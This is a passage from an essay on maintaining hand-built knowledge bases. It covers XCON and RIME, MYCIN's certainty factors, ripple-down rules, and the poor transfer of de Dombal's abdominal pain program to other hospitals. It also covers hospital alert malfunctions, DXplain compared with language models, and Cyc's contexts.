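With only the first two rules, the program always checks the panel space for a multiplexer, because rule 2 is a special case of rule 1. Now somebody adds rule 3 with disk controllers in mind. When a multiplexer is waiting and the box is short of power, rules 2 and 3 both match and neither is a special case of the other. The program then chooses between them using some other tie-breaking strategy in the language, which the person who added rule 3 may never have thought about.

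This method of choosing lets an engineer add an exception without editing the general rule, much as the Ab conditions do in McCarthy's puzzle. The drawback is that the order of events depends on how many facts each rule matches and isn't written anywhere in the program.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor call the maintenance of XCON a "nightmare" in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (1991). They attribute much of the difficulty of maintaining large rule bases to rules whose function nobody has properly specified. An engineer could read such a rule's conditions and actions and still not know whether it was meant to state a fact about hardware or to make one step happen before another.

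DEC responded with RIME, a new rule language whose name stood for "R1's implicit made explicit". Engineers using RIME divided the work into named problem spaces and declared each rule's role, such as proposing an action, ruling one out or carrying one out, so the order of events no longer depended on which rules happened to match. Engineers could also specialise in one part of the product range, because DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain.

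Bachant (1988) adds in *RIME* that even after years of daily use, people did not understand XCON's task well enough to design an automated tool for acquiring its knowledge. RIME was partly an attempt to find out what the rules were doing. While DEC was still writing the new version, Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier it would be to maintain, so their study is evidence about the design and can't show how the system held up over years of use.

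### A language that can express less

AT&T tried a different remedy, which was to write the product knowledge in a language with very few constructions. Its configurator, PROSE, used C-Classic, a language for describing categories of things and the limits on their attributes. One type of shelf, for example, has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack share. If "monitor packs" stands for the number of packs of one kind, the limit on the other kind is:

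DS1 packs ≤ 7 − monitor packs

The shelf can hold at most five DS1 packs when two monitor packs are installed, so C-Classic reports a contradiction if a customer asks for six. It also catches many inconsistencies earlier, when engineers compile the knowledge base. Wright and colleagues compare this to a programming language that does not allow adding a number to a name. They found that product experts could understand the descriptions with a little help, so the experts could check them during code inspections.

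C-Classic has no way to express negation and no true "or", so an engineer can't write that a shelf contains either a DS1 or a DS3 module without specifying which. The designers of C-Classic's ancestors left such constructions out because Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman had worked out in the 1980s that the more a language can express, the longer it can take to reason in it.

Each "or" statement added to a knowledge base can double the number of combinations a program has to check. Suppose a knowledge base contains n separate statements of the form "shelf k holds a module of type A or type B". To prove that a conclusion is true whatever the shelves hold, a program may have to check all 2ⁿ combinations. Ten shelves give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Clever methods can often skip most of them, but no known method does so in every case.

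Levesque and Brachman found that adding a single construction to a representation language can make reasoning in it much harder. They studied how long it takes to decide whether one description is more general than another, for instance whether every "person whose children are all doctors" must be a "person". In a language that has "and", "all of whose children are" and "has at least one child", the time grows roughly with the square of the length of the descriptions. Adding a construction that restricts a relation, as in "child who is a doctor", made the problem at least as hard as a large class of problems for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

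A system's designer can therefore choose a less expressive language with guaranteed fast answers, or a more expressive one that might stall. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders describe a similar trade-off for people who build systems. A simpler representation is easier for them to use but limits what they can express. MYCIN used the same kind of rule for definitions, for causes and for chance associations at one hospital, and its builders came to think that separating these would have made the knowledge easier to maintain.

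A less expressive rule language can also make a rule base larger. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) describe a method that limits what rules can express in order to cap the computation needed to match them. Encoding a task then takes many more rules, and growth in the number of rules had hurt DEC.

Wright and colleagues report no major problems describing AT&T's products without "or" and "not". This is partly because engineers could get round C-Classic's limits by calling procedures written in the programming language C. A configurator is also a favourable case, because AT&T's engineering drawings list what customers can order. It would be harder to describe a patient in a language that can't express "not allergic to penicillin" or "either a virus or a bacterium".

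### Certainty factors in combination

MYCIN's rules affect one another through arithmetic. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive certainty factors a and b, the engine combines them with this formula:

a + b − ab

The first rule raises the certainty to a, leaving a gap of 1 − a to full certainty, and the second closes a fraction b of that gap. In the earlier example, one rule supported the Enterobacteriaceae at 0.48. If another supports them at 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.48 + 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.74.

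This is reasonable when the rules rest on separate evidence. But suppose one doctor writes a rule that recent bowel surgery suggests *Bacteroides*, at 0.6. Some time later, another doctor writes that an infection which entered through the gut suggests *Bacteroides*, also at 0.6. A patient arrives for whom the surgery is the only reason to think that the infection came through the gut. Both rules fire:

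0.6 + 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.84

The surgery is the only evidence, and it justifies 0.6. A third rule based on the same surgery would raise the total to 0.94, and five such rules would raise it to 0.99. Each rule gives the right number when it is the only one to fire.

A doctor who knew about both rules could merge them into one, but MYCIN's builders had hoped that nobody would need to know about the other rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of their book on the project, says they had to qualify this hope. Some experts could choose a certainty factor only after looking at similar rules to see whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker. The builders had also expected experts to be able to ignore how the engine would use a rule and combine its certainty factor with others, but experts sometimes needed to understand this too.

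EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical knowledge, automatically compared each new rule with existing rules about the same attribute. It warned the rule's author if two rules drew conflicting conclusions from identical conditions, or if one rule's conditions were a subset of another's. The two *Bacteroides* rules would pass this check, because one has a condition about surgery and the other has one about the gut.

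David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz argued in the 1980s that the difficulty applies to uncertain rules in general, not just to MYCIN's formula. Classical logic is monotonic, so people can add and read its rules one at a time, regardless of what else the knowledge base contains or how the program established the rules' conditions. But the proper effect of a rule that A makes B *likely* can depend on how the program established A, as the surgery example shows.

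The effect of a rule also depends on what else is known. A ringing burglar alarm makes a burglary likely. If the radio then reports an earthquake, which can also set off alarms, a burglary becomes much less likely, although the alarm is still ringing. In probability notation, P(burglary | alarm) does not determine P(burglary | alarm, earthquake). Whoever writes the alarm rule therefore has to consider earthquakes and, in the worst case, every combination of other evidence (1,024 combinations for ten more yes-or-no facts).

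Heckerman and Horvitz concluded that uncertain rules are modular only under strong assumptions of independence, which often don't hold in real subjects. They favoured belief networks, in which the author draws a diagram showing which facts depend directly on which others and supplies probabilities for those links. The diagram is also hand-engineered, but it records dependencies that a list of separate rules leaves out.

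The argument seems mathematically correct, but its practical importance depends on how often rules overlap and whether the resulting errors change any decision. MYCIN performed as well as specialists despite its formula. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that another system built with EMYCIN did well with every certainty factor set to 1. MYCIN also chose drugs to cover all the organisms with enough evidence behind them, perhaps half a dozen, so raising one organism's certainty from 0.6 to 0.84 might well have left the prescription the same. Such errors would matter more in a system whose answers ranked close together, or one whose rules were written by many people who had never met. The builders of Cyc, the common-sense project, eventually gave up numeric certainty.

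### Getting knowledge out of experts

Obtaining rules was so slow that the problem became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. MYCIN's builders had already met it in DENDRAL, an earlier chemistry program. At first, DENDRAL's code contained the fact that carbon has an atomic weight of 12, so a programmer had to edit a function whenever a new element came up. Moving such facts into a table solved that part of the problem.

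The conversation between people remained slow. An expert explained a rule to a knowledge engineer, who knew much less about the subject but had to translate the rule into a form the program could use. The engineer changed the knowledge base and ran old cases, sometimes in an overnight batch, to see whether the change had broken anything. If it had, the two talked again. If not, the expert tried new cases until one went wrong, and then they started over.

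Maintaining a medical knowledge base can still be much less work than maintaining XCON. QMR, a large diagnostic program for internal medicine, stored its knowledge as disease profiles, each listing the findings that go with one disease. In a 1995 study, five physicians who had not helped build QMR independently updated a total of 15 profiles. A review group corrected each update, and the researchers treated the corrected version as the standard. They compared it with the original profile, entry by entry, and recorded the reason for each change and any published evidence the physician cited.

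The revisions changed 16% of the entries. This isn't directly comparable to XCON's 50% a year, because it is the difference between two versions of a profile, not an annual rate. It suggests that other doctors still agreed with most of what the original team had written about these diseases, though fifteen profiles are a small sample. Medical facts probably also change more slowly than a computer company's catalogue.

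The form of the knowledge also helped. A profile describes a disease and contains no instructions about what to do next, so a physician could revise one disease's profile without tracing the order in which rules would fire. Medical experts could do most of the maintenance with little help from knowledge engineers.

### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and colleagues in Australia encountered this problem while maintaining Garvan ES1, a system that added comments to hormone test results for family doctors. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* (Compton, Ramadan and colleagues) reports that adding rules to an ordinary rule base was easy but "invariably affected the prior performance of the system". With their solution, ripple-down rules, experts never edit or delete a rule. When the program makes a mistake, an expert adds an exception that applies only in the circumstances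 where the mistake occurred.

Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains the method with animals. The first case is a frog, and the expert writes a rule that an animal which croaks is a frog. The next case is a leopard, so the expert adds a rule for animals that don't croak: if such an animal has black spots, it is a leopard. Then a toad arrives, which croaks and has black spots:

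1. The program finds that the animal croaks and concludes that it is a frog. It never reaches the leopard rule.
2. The expert rejects this answer and enters "toad".
3. The program has kept the original frog as the case that led to the first rule. It shows the expert how the two animals differ.
4. The expert picks a difference, such as the toad's short back legs.
5. The program attaches a new rule beneath the frog rule: *except if* the back legs are short, in which case it is a toad.

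The new rule can't affect leopards, because the system checks it only for animals that croak. It can't change the answer for the stored frog either, because the expert had to choose a feature that the stored frog lacks. The expert only has to explain why the new case differs from the stored one, which requires no knowledge of the rest of the rule base and no theory of amphibians. Richards argues that experts are good at this, since they justify conclusions in a particular context and rarely explain how they reach them.

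The method allows local exceptions of the kind McCarthy wanted, without requiring the author to foresee where they will arise. It guarantees only that the stored cases keep their answers, and the answers to other cases might change. The system would have given the right answer for a frog with unusually short legs before the toad exception was added, but it will now give the wrong one until an expert notices and adds an exception to the exception.

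The method still has an impressive maintenance record. Pathologists used it to build PEIRS, a system that interpreted laboratory results, and did most of that work while the system was in routine use. One expert added about 2,400 rules at roughly three minutes each, a total of about 120 hours. According to Compton and colleagues, the effort of adding a rule stayed close to constant as the system grew. PEIRS was in use for four years and covered about a quarter of chemical pathology.

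Compton, Peters and colleagues (2005) report on a later commercial system at another laboratory, where pathologists added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months while the program interpreted 6 million cases. According to the logs, they took an average of 77 seconds to add a rule. The rules belonged to several knowledge bases, so this was not a single system larger than XCON. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, also by Compton and colleagues, used a company's logs to show that experts could add knowledge very quickly, whatever the size or age of the knowledge base. The evidence comes from the method's inventors and a company that sells it, but records of daily use over several years are rare in this field.

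With this method, an expert may have to enter the same knowledge twice, because an exception attached to one rule does not apply to cases that follow another path. In Richards's example, five rules identify five animals. If the expert later wants the program to give the type of animal as well (amphibian or mammal), each rule needs an exception that gives both answers, for a total of ten rules. A newer version that allows several conclusions at once needs eight. Compton and colleagues found less repetition in practice than they had expected.

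Ripple-down rules also depend on a steady supply of cases and an expert who reviews the answers. Pathology has both. When the varenicline alert failed, it produced no output, so there were no cases for an expert to correct. Most of the successes involve classification, whereas XCON had to construct a configuration. Compton and colleagues did extend the method to a small configuration problem, choosing the components and conditions of a chemical analysis, with results they called surprisingly good. No ripple-down system seems to have handled a catalogue that changed as fast as DEC's.

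### Rules that language models write

Language models can now do some of the knowledge engineer's work. *RuleChef (2026)* describes a system that uses a model to turn examples, corrections and written feedback into rules that people can read and edit. The rules run without the model, so they need little computation and give the same answer every time. After each revision, the system measures the effect on examples it did not use to write the rules. When two rules conflict, it prefers the one that was right more often on those examples. For such conflicts, XCON's engineers had to rely on the number of facts each rule matched, which is a much poorer guide to which rule is correct.

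*RIMRULE (2026)* describes a way to limit the growth of a rule library. A language model examines the failures of an AI agent that uses software tools and proposes a rule to correct each one. Because this step alone would make the library grow with every mistake, a second stage tries deleting each rule or making it more general, and keeps a change only if it lowers a score called the description length. Broadly, that score counts both the length of the rules and the errors they leave uncorrected, so a rule must prevent enough errors to offset its length.

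These systems reduce the time it takes to write a rule and check whether it interferes with others. Someone must still supply correct examples, and the tests are only as reliable as those examples. Held-out data usually come from the same place and period as the data used to write the rules, so a rule could pass every test and still be wrong at another hospital in the same city.

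## What happens when a knowledge base moves, or the systems around it change?

Moving a set of rules to another hospital directly tests how much they depend on the place where they were written. Medicine has unusually good records of this because hospitals log what their software does and often learn later what was wrong with the patient.

MYCIN matched specialists on the diseases it was built for, blood infections and meningitis, but it was still not in routine use in 1984. McCarthy asked experts in the field whether it would be right to sell it to doctors for their microcomputers. Some approved, provided that someone kept it up to date with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. Others considered it far from usable because it could not detect when it had reached its limits. McCarthy thought this objection might partly reflect programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots.

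MYCIN's failure with *Legionella* supports the worry about updates. Its ontology already had a category for bacteria, so somebody could have added the new organism and written rules about it. The cholera case is harder to repair. Two weeks of tetracycline would kill the bacteria, but the patient could die first. To detect this, MYCIN would have had to compare the time the drug needs with the time the patient has left, and its ontology contained neither illness nor death. A special rule about replacing fluids would fix the advice for cholera, but the program still could not make the same comparison for any other disease that kills quickly.

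### The abdominal pain program outside Leeds

Around 1970, Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds built a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain. The program took a patient's history and examination findings and gave probabilities for seven diagnoses, including "non-specific abdominal pain" (Hasman, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, 1999).

Only part of this program was hand-engineered. People chose the seven diagnoses and the questions. They tested whether different doctors interpreted each question the same way, dropped the questions that failed, and defined the rest precisely. But the numbers came from patient records. De Dombal's team also tried numbers that clinicians had estimated, much as MYCIN's experts had supplied certainty factors, and the program did significantly worse with those.

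The program combined the numbers with Bayes's rule. For a disease D and a set of findings F:

P(D | F) = P(D) × P(F | D) / P(F)

P(D) is the share of the hospital's patients who have the disease, and P(F | D) is how often patients with that disease show those findings. Both can change from one hospital to another. Here is a made-up example with only two possible diagnoses, appendicitis and non-specific pain, and one sign:

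| Setting | Patients with appendicitis | Sign present in appendicitis | Sign present in non-specific pain | Probability of appendicitis, given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ward | 30% | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Emergency department | 10% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Ward where doctors record the sign more readily | 30% | 60% | 30% | 46% |

A program with the surgical ward's numbers would diagnose appendicitis in all three places, but with the correct local numbers it would do so only in the first. The list of diagnoses and the question about the sign are the same in all three.

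At the General Infirmary in Leeds in 1971, de Dombal's program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain was right in 91.8% of about 300 cases and did better than senior clinicians. Lilford's *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning* contrasts this with a trial in Copenhagen, where the program was right in 65%. Two much larger British studies followed. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) tried the program at eight hospitals. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested CAD-A, a program for the same condition, on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals.

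| Where | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|
| General Infirmary, Leeds, 1971 | 91.8% |
| Bispebjerg Hospital, Copenhagen, 1976 | 65% |
| Eight hospitals in England, 1986 | 68.2% overall |
| Three Scottish hospitals, 1989 (CAD-A) | 48–59% |

These figures are not strictly comparable. The 68.2% leaves out patients whose diagnosis seemed so obvious that the doctor did not use the computer, and including them raises it to just over 70%. More junior doctors also took part than in the original study. Two of the eight hospitals, including the General Infirmary, were in Leeds, so distance from Leeds can't fully explain the difference.

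Even a move within one hospital could change the mix of patients. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) studied 1,537 people who came to the General Infirmary's emergency department with apparent acute abdominal pain. They excluded 341, more than a fifth, because the pain had lasted over a week, was incidental to another condition or had gone by the time the patient arrived.

The Scottish results are the most damaging, because clinicians at the same hospitals were right in 65% of cases and their accuracy did not vary between sites. An amended program, DIAG, was right in 56–62%. Sutton concluded that programs using Bayes's formula had no useful role in diagnosing this condition.

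### Numbers, categories and words

Lea and Jones give several reasons for the drop in Copenhagen in a 2024 article, which the newsletter *A Country Doctor Reads* quotes at length. One is that pancreatitis took a different range of forms there, possibly because people drank differently. A hospital can correct this fault in the numbers by counting its own patients.

Another reason was that the Leeds data excluded patients with salpingitis (an infection of the fallopian tubes) or urinary tract stones, while the Copenhagen patients included them. Recounting cannot correct this unless somebody also adds the missing diagnoses to the program's list. A program that divides all the probability among seven diagnoses will be wrong about any patient who has an eighth, whatever numbers it uses.

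Patients in the two cities also described their pain differently. Hasman reports that doctors at different sites interpreted the program's terms differently too, which could make it dangerous to use. When that happens, the same answers on the form no longer mean what they meant in Leeds, so the old probabilities don't apply to them.

The 65% does not show how much each of these problems contributed, but the numbers alone were a serious problem. *Geographical variation in disease presentation* (1981) draws on international studies that included 6,000 patients with acute abdominal pain. It concludes that the frequency of diseases and of their symptoms varied enough between places to threaten the widespread use of any automated system. It proposes pooling cases from many countries, with diseases and symptoms defined in advance. Adams and colleagues used such a pool, with 6,000 patients from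 13 countries, and still got 68.2%. A pooled average may not fit any one hospital well.

The hand-chosen questions seem to have travelled better than the probabilities. In Adams and colleagues' trial, the first doctor to see a patient was right in 45.6% of cases before the program arrived and 65.3% afterwards. The proportion of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgeons removed them fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. At four of the hospitals, the researchers separated the effects of the paper form, the computer and feedback on each doctor's performance:

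| What doctors had | Accuracy of initial diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Structured form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or higher |

The form alone accounts for 11 of the 19 points that doctors gained from the form and the computer together. It listed questions worth asking about a painful abdomen and needed no probabilities. The baseline came from an earlier period, so some of the gain may be due to doctors taking more care during a trial. In the review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), Sutton criticises the design of many studies in this field but accepts that patients did better after the system arrived. Sutton attributes much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback, and recommends that future work concentrate on those rather than on the computer.

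Hasman adds that attempts to extend the program to conditions such as gynaecological disorders and indigestion failed. De Dombal came to believe that such a system should cover one area of medicine, and preferably one clinical problem. But doctors have fewer reasons to use a narrow system. The desktop version took about five minutes per patient, too long for a doctor with 15 to 20 patients a day, and it was never widely used.

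### Four alerts at one hospital

Rules inside an electronic patient record avoid that problem because the data are already there, but the rules then depend on every system that supplies the data. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They had access to the source code, the logs and the people who had built the system.

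One rule concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often disturbs the thyroid gland. In outline, it was:

on amiodarone for at least a year ∧ no thyroid test in the past year → suggest a thyroid test

In November 2009 the hospital's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, which still checked for 40. Its medical knowledge was as sound as before, but it no longer matched new patients on the drug.

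The error had no visible effect for the first year, because the alert applied only to patients who had taken the drug for at least a year. Existing patients kept code 40 in their records, so their alerts continued. After the first year, the number of alerts fell slowly as these patients stopped taking the drug and new patients started it. In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the alert to other researchers when it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day, 39 months after the error began.

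To estimate how many alerts were missing, the researchers fitted a linear model to the days when an alert was working, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends. They then compared its predictions with the number of alerts during the failure. For amiodarone, the model predicted 33,293 alerts and the system produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. The number of patients affected was smaller, since one patient can set off the same alert many times.

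Wright and colleagues then drew graphs for all 201 active alerts and found that one had stopped completely for more than two years. It reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires. The written change log had no entry for the rule since 2006, and a fault in the automatic log kept the researchers from reconstructing the edits, so they restored old backup tapes. The tapes showed that somebody had added two conditions, one on the patient's sex and one on whether the patient smoked. Neither specified a value to match, so both were always false and the rule could never fire. The editor may have meant to change a different rule. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording it.

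The other two failures produced too many alerts. A software upgrade included a small cleanup of the code that processes reminders, which was not supposed to change how that code behaved. Afterwards, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test.

The last failure involved a rule that recommends drugs such as aspirin, which make blood less likely to clot, for patients with coronary artery disease who are not already taking one. The rule referred to a class of drugs instead of listing each one, so that it would be easier to maintain, and an outside service determined which drugs belonged to the class. After someone restarted that service's server, a database fault caused it to return an empty list. The hospital's system then recommended the drugs for every patient with the disease, including those already on aspirin.

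| Alert | What changed | Duration | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug's internal code | 39 months | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two stray conditions in the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Reminders throughout the system | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Anti-clotting drugs for heart patients | Outside classification service | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

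Someone changed the rule only in the lead case. In the other three cases, the rule's text stayed the same while something else in the computer system changed.

The two silent failures lasted for years, while users reported the two noisy ones almost at once. Which kind a hospital gets can depend on a detail as small as whether a condition tests for the presence or the absence of an item. The amiodarone rule checks that the patient is taking the drug and has not had a recent thyroid test. When the drug's code changes, the system no longer finds the drug, and the alert disappears. If the laboratory changed the code for the thyroid test instead, the system would no longer find the test, and doctors would soon complain that the alert kept appearing for patients who had just been tested.

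A rule that names individual drug codes needs editing whenever one of those codes changes, as with amiodarone. Naming a class of drugs instead avoids this work, but the rule fails if the class is wrong, as it did for these heart patients and for the smokers in the varenicline case.

### How common this is

One hospital with its own home-made software might be exceptional, so the researchers sent a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital computing. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed a software upgrade for at least one malfunction, and 18 blamed a change to codes or data fields. None was totally confident that their hospital would prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. The sample is small,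 and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, so 93% is not a reliable estimate for all hospitals. But as far as the researchers could tell, the respondents mostly used commercial software, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to the Boston hospital.

A follow-up, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, gathered 68 cases from 14 American sites and sorted them by cause:

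| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mistake in building a correctly designed rule | 14 |
| Mistake in the design of the rule | 11 |
| New code or term, rule not updated | 10 |
| Defect in the record software | 10 |
| Move from one computing environment to another | 7 |
| Change in the values or units of a data item | 6 |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 |
| Alert text that did not match the rule's logic | 3 |
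| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 |
| Shared component edited for another rule | 1 |

In 37 of the 68 cases, the rule had never worked properly in live use, so hand-written rules can be faulty from the start rather than decaying later. One alert for users of an inhaled steroid also appeared for people using the same drug as a nasal spray, because its builder had not specified the route. The other 31 rules worked at first and failed later. In one case, changing the unit for body weight from pounds to kilograms disrupted rules that used weight in calculations.

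Even moving a rule between two copies of the system at the same hospital caused problems. Staff usually write a rule on one copy, test it on another and then transfer it to the live copy. Some staff had to rebuild each rule by hand at every stage, and others transferred a rule without the list of drugs it relied on.

Users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions. They notice unwanted alerts far more readily than missing ones, so the 18 cases in which a rule failed to fire are probably an undercount.

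A rule can also depend on information that people never recorded consistently. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes an alert meant to ensure vaccination for patients who had had their spleen removed, which makes them more vulnerable to certain infections. The alert relied on each patient's problem list, a summary that doctors maintain. Of the patients whose records mentioned the operation somewhere, 71% did not have it on that list. The hospital responded by adding another alert to get doctors to complete the list.

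Monitoring can greatly shorten silent failures. One hospital in the 2017 collection used an outside service to judge whether requests for scans were appropriate. When a connection fault stopped the advice, nobody complained, but automatic monitoring detected that a rule that normally fired more than 1,000 times a day had dropped to zero. The failure lasted four days. A simple count would have caught the failure of the lead alert just as easily. It would have been less useful for amiodarone, because the number of alerts fell gradually and never reached zero. Wright and colleagues also recommend retesting existing rules after any change and warning the people who maintain them before anyone changes a code.

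### DXplain, four decades on

A hand-built medical knowledge base can last if people keep working on it. Massachusetts General Hospital has had DXplain, a program that suggests diagnoses, since 1984, according to *Traditional AI better at diagnosis* in Becker's Hospital Review. DXplain's knowledge base contains more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings, with hundreds of thousands of data points linking them. Unlike de Dombal's program, it covers a wide range of diseases.

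Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared it with two language models, ChatGPT version 4 and Gemini 1.5. They used 36 difficult cases, drawn from real patients at three academic medical centres, that apparently nobody had ever published, so the models were unlikely to have met them in training. Each system produced a ranked list of 25 possible diagnoses. The table gives the number of cases, out of 36, in which the list included the right one when DXplain received all the clinical findings:

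| | DXplain | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the list, without laboratory results | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Anywhere in the list, with laboratory results | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| In the top five, without laboratory results | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 | 13 | 8 |

DXplain did at least as well in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Feldman and colleagues work in the laboratory that built DXplain, though they took some precautions. Six physicians from outside the DXplain team picked out the findings in each case, and two team members who did not know the diagnoses translated these findings into DXplain's vocabulary.

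DXplain needed that translation because, unlike the language models, it could not read the case as a doctor had written it. Like MYCIN, it relied on people to describe the patient in its symbols. The cases are good evidence that DXplain's knowledge holds up for patients from several hospitals, but they were more than 20 years old, so they don't show that it has kept up with recent medicine.

The rankings may depend heavily on how a language model is questioned. Feldman and colleagues cite a test by Rutledge on the same 36 cases, in which ChatGPT's top six diagnoses included the right one 61% of the time. In their own test, which asked for 25 diagnoses, the right one was in the top five 36% of the time. The difference between counting the top six and the top five seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

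Feldman and colleagues tested both models in March 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to current ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a larger study, published in April 2026 by researchers at Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where DXplain is based. In 2025 they gave 21 general-purpose language models 29 standardised cases in stages and found that the models often handled diagnostic situations badly. The cases and scoring differed from Feldman and colleagues', so the results can't establish whether DXplain would still do better than language models.

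DXplain did not list the right diagnosis in nine of the 36 cases, although its knowledge base included all 36 diseases. Each language model found four of those nine, and between them they found six. Feldman and colleagues could explain several of DXplain's misses. Sometimes the findings were vague, such as fever and chills, and the program favoured common diseases over the rare one the patient had. In one case, the profile of a blood disorder lacked a relevant laboratory finding. In another, a patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta had a three-week history of chest pain, and the profile counted such a long history too heavily against that diagnosis. DXplain's maintainers can correct that profile by changing one weight.

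## Did Cyc show that enough hand-written common sense removes brittleness?

DXplain's users had to translate each case into the program's vocabulary, and MYCIN's users had to notice when its advice was absurd. Both programs relied on their users for common sense. Doug Lenat started Cyc because he thought programs would stay brittle until they had common sense of their own.

### A critical mass of knowledge

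A program that diagnoses skin diseases may well diagnose measles if a user describes the reddish spots on a rusty car. A rule that cars don't catch measles would prevent only this one mistake. Lenat wanted programs to have enough general knowledge about cars, people and illness to work out that the question made no sense. In 1987 he and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program whose specialist knowledge runs out should fall back on more general knowledge, or draw an analogy with a distant subject.

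The rest of the hypothesis was about labor, since nobody could write down everything. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) describes a plan to write about a million axioms by hand as a "critical mass". From the mid-1990s, these would be enough for the program to collect further knowledge by reading and learning. Lenat thought people had to supply the first axioms because both people and programs learn things close to what they already know. He writes that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd started with little hope of success but saw no alternative.

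Lenat made many forecasts over the years:

| Year | Size or effort so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just begun | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 |
| 1986 | | At least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years to finish, probably twice that |
| 1989 | | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc |
| 1995 | About 1 million assertions, 100 person-years | High hopes for reading and learning within ten years |
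| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public online |

In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge. In the 2025 essay *Cyc*, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat's upper estimate of the effort in 1986 was therefore about right, although Cyc ended up with about 60 times as many assertions as the number of rules he had forecast. But in 2023 people were still checking each axiom by hand, and Cyc had not begun to learn by reading on its own.

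The rate of growth gives a rough test of the "critical mass" idea. Up to 1995, the team wrote about 10,000 assertions per person-year. Over the next 1,900 person-years, the average was about 15,000, or 50% more. If Cyc had become able to read for itself, the rate should have risen enormously. The average hides a late change, though, as the cost per assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. Liu suggests that the existing knowledge may have finally begun to help, or that the later additions were mostly business rules, which are easier to write down than common sense.

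Lenat considered the number of assertions a misleading measure, with some justification, because one general assertion can replace millions of specific ones.

### Writing down what texts leave out

The team began with encyclopedia articles but soon turned to the knowledge that writers assume their readers already have. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate the method with a sentence about a horse that someone led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Any reader can tell that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "roof" replaced "head". From this pair of sentences, an ontologist (someone who writes knowledge into Cyc) gets the facts that horses have heads, barns don't, and barns have roofs.

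The ontologist then makes each fact as general as possible while keeping it usually true. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads". "Different horses don't share a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Claiming that different objects share nothing would go too far, because two objects can have the same owner or price.

Telling Cyc that no moose is a mouse, and likewise for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing, would take about 50 million assertions. Cyc's ontologists instead connected it to the standard biological classification and added one default rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. New rules in XCON increased the number of possible interactions, whereas this rule greatly reduced the number of assertions Cyc needed. This reduction is probably the best argument for building one large,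 shared ontology.

Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally produced less in total, because their work was less coherent and they had more layers of management.

### Noses, darkness and heart surgery

Cyc includes the assertion that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This is true in an office, but in total darkness you can see neither, and during heart surgery the surgeon can see the heart.

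Cyc's team first tried to remove the context from every assertion and put all the assertions into one pool. They later divided the pool into microtheories, which are bundles of assertions that hold under the same stated assumptions. Lenat lists some assumptions behind the everyday claim about noses: the people involved are more or less healthy, sane, sighted and not babies, and there is enough light.

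McCarthy and R. V. Guha, one of Cyc's main designers, developed a notation for such claims. The formula ist(c, p) means that statement p is true in context c. In simplified form, the assertion about noses becomes:

ist(Everyday, x faces y → x can see y's nose)

Now suppose a program needs this knowledge in a context called PowerCut, which covers a house at night after the electricity has failed. It can import the assertion, but it must also import any assumption that the two contexts don't share. Both contexts assume that people can see, so that assumption can stay behind. PowerCut doesn't assume that there is light, so the light becomes an explicit condition:

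ist(PowerCut, there is enough light ∧ x faces y → x can see y's nose)

The general pattern is:

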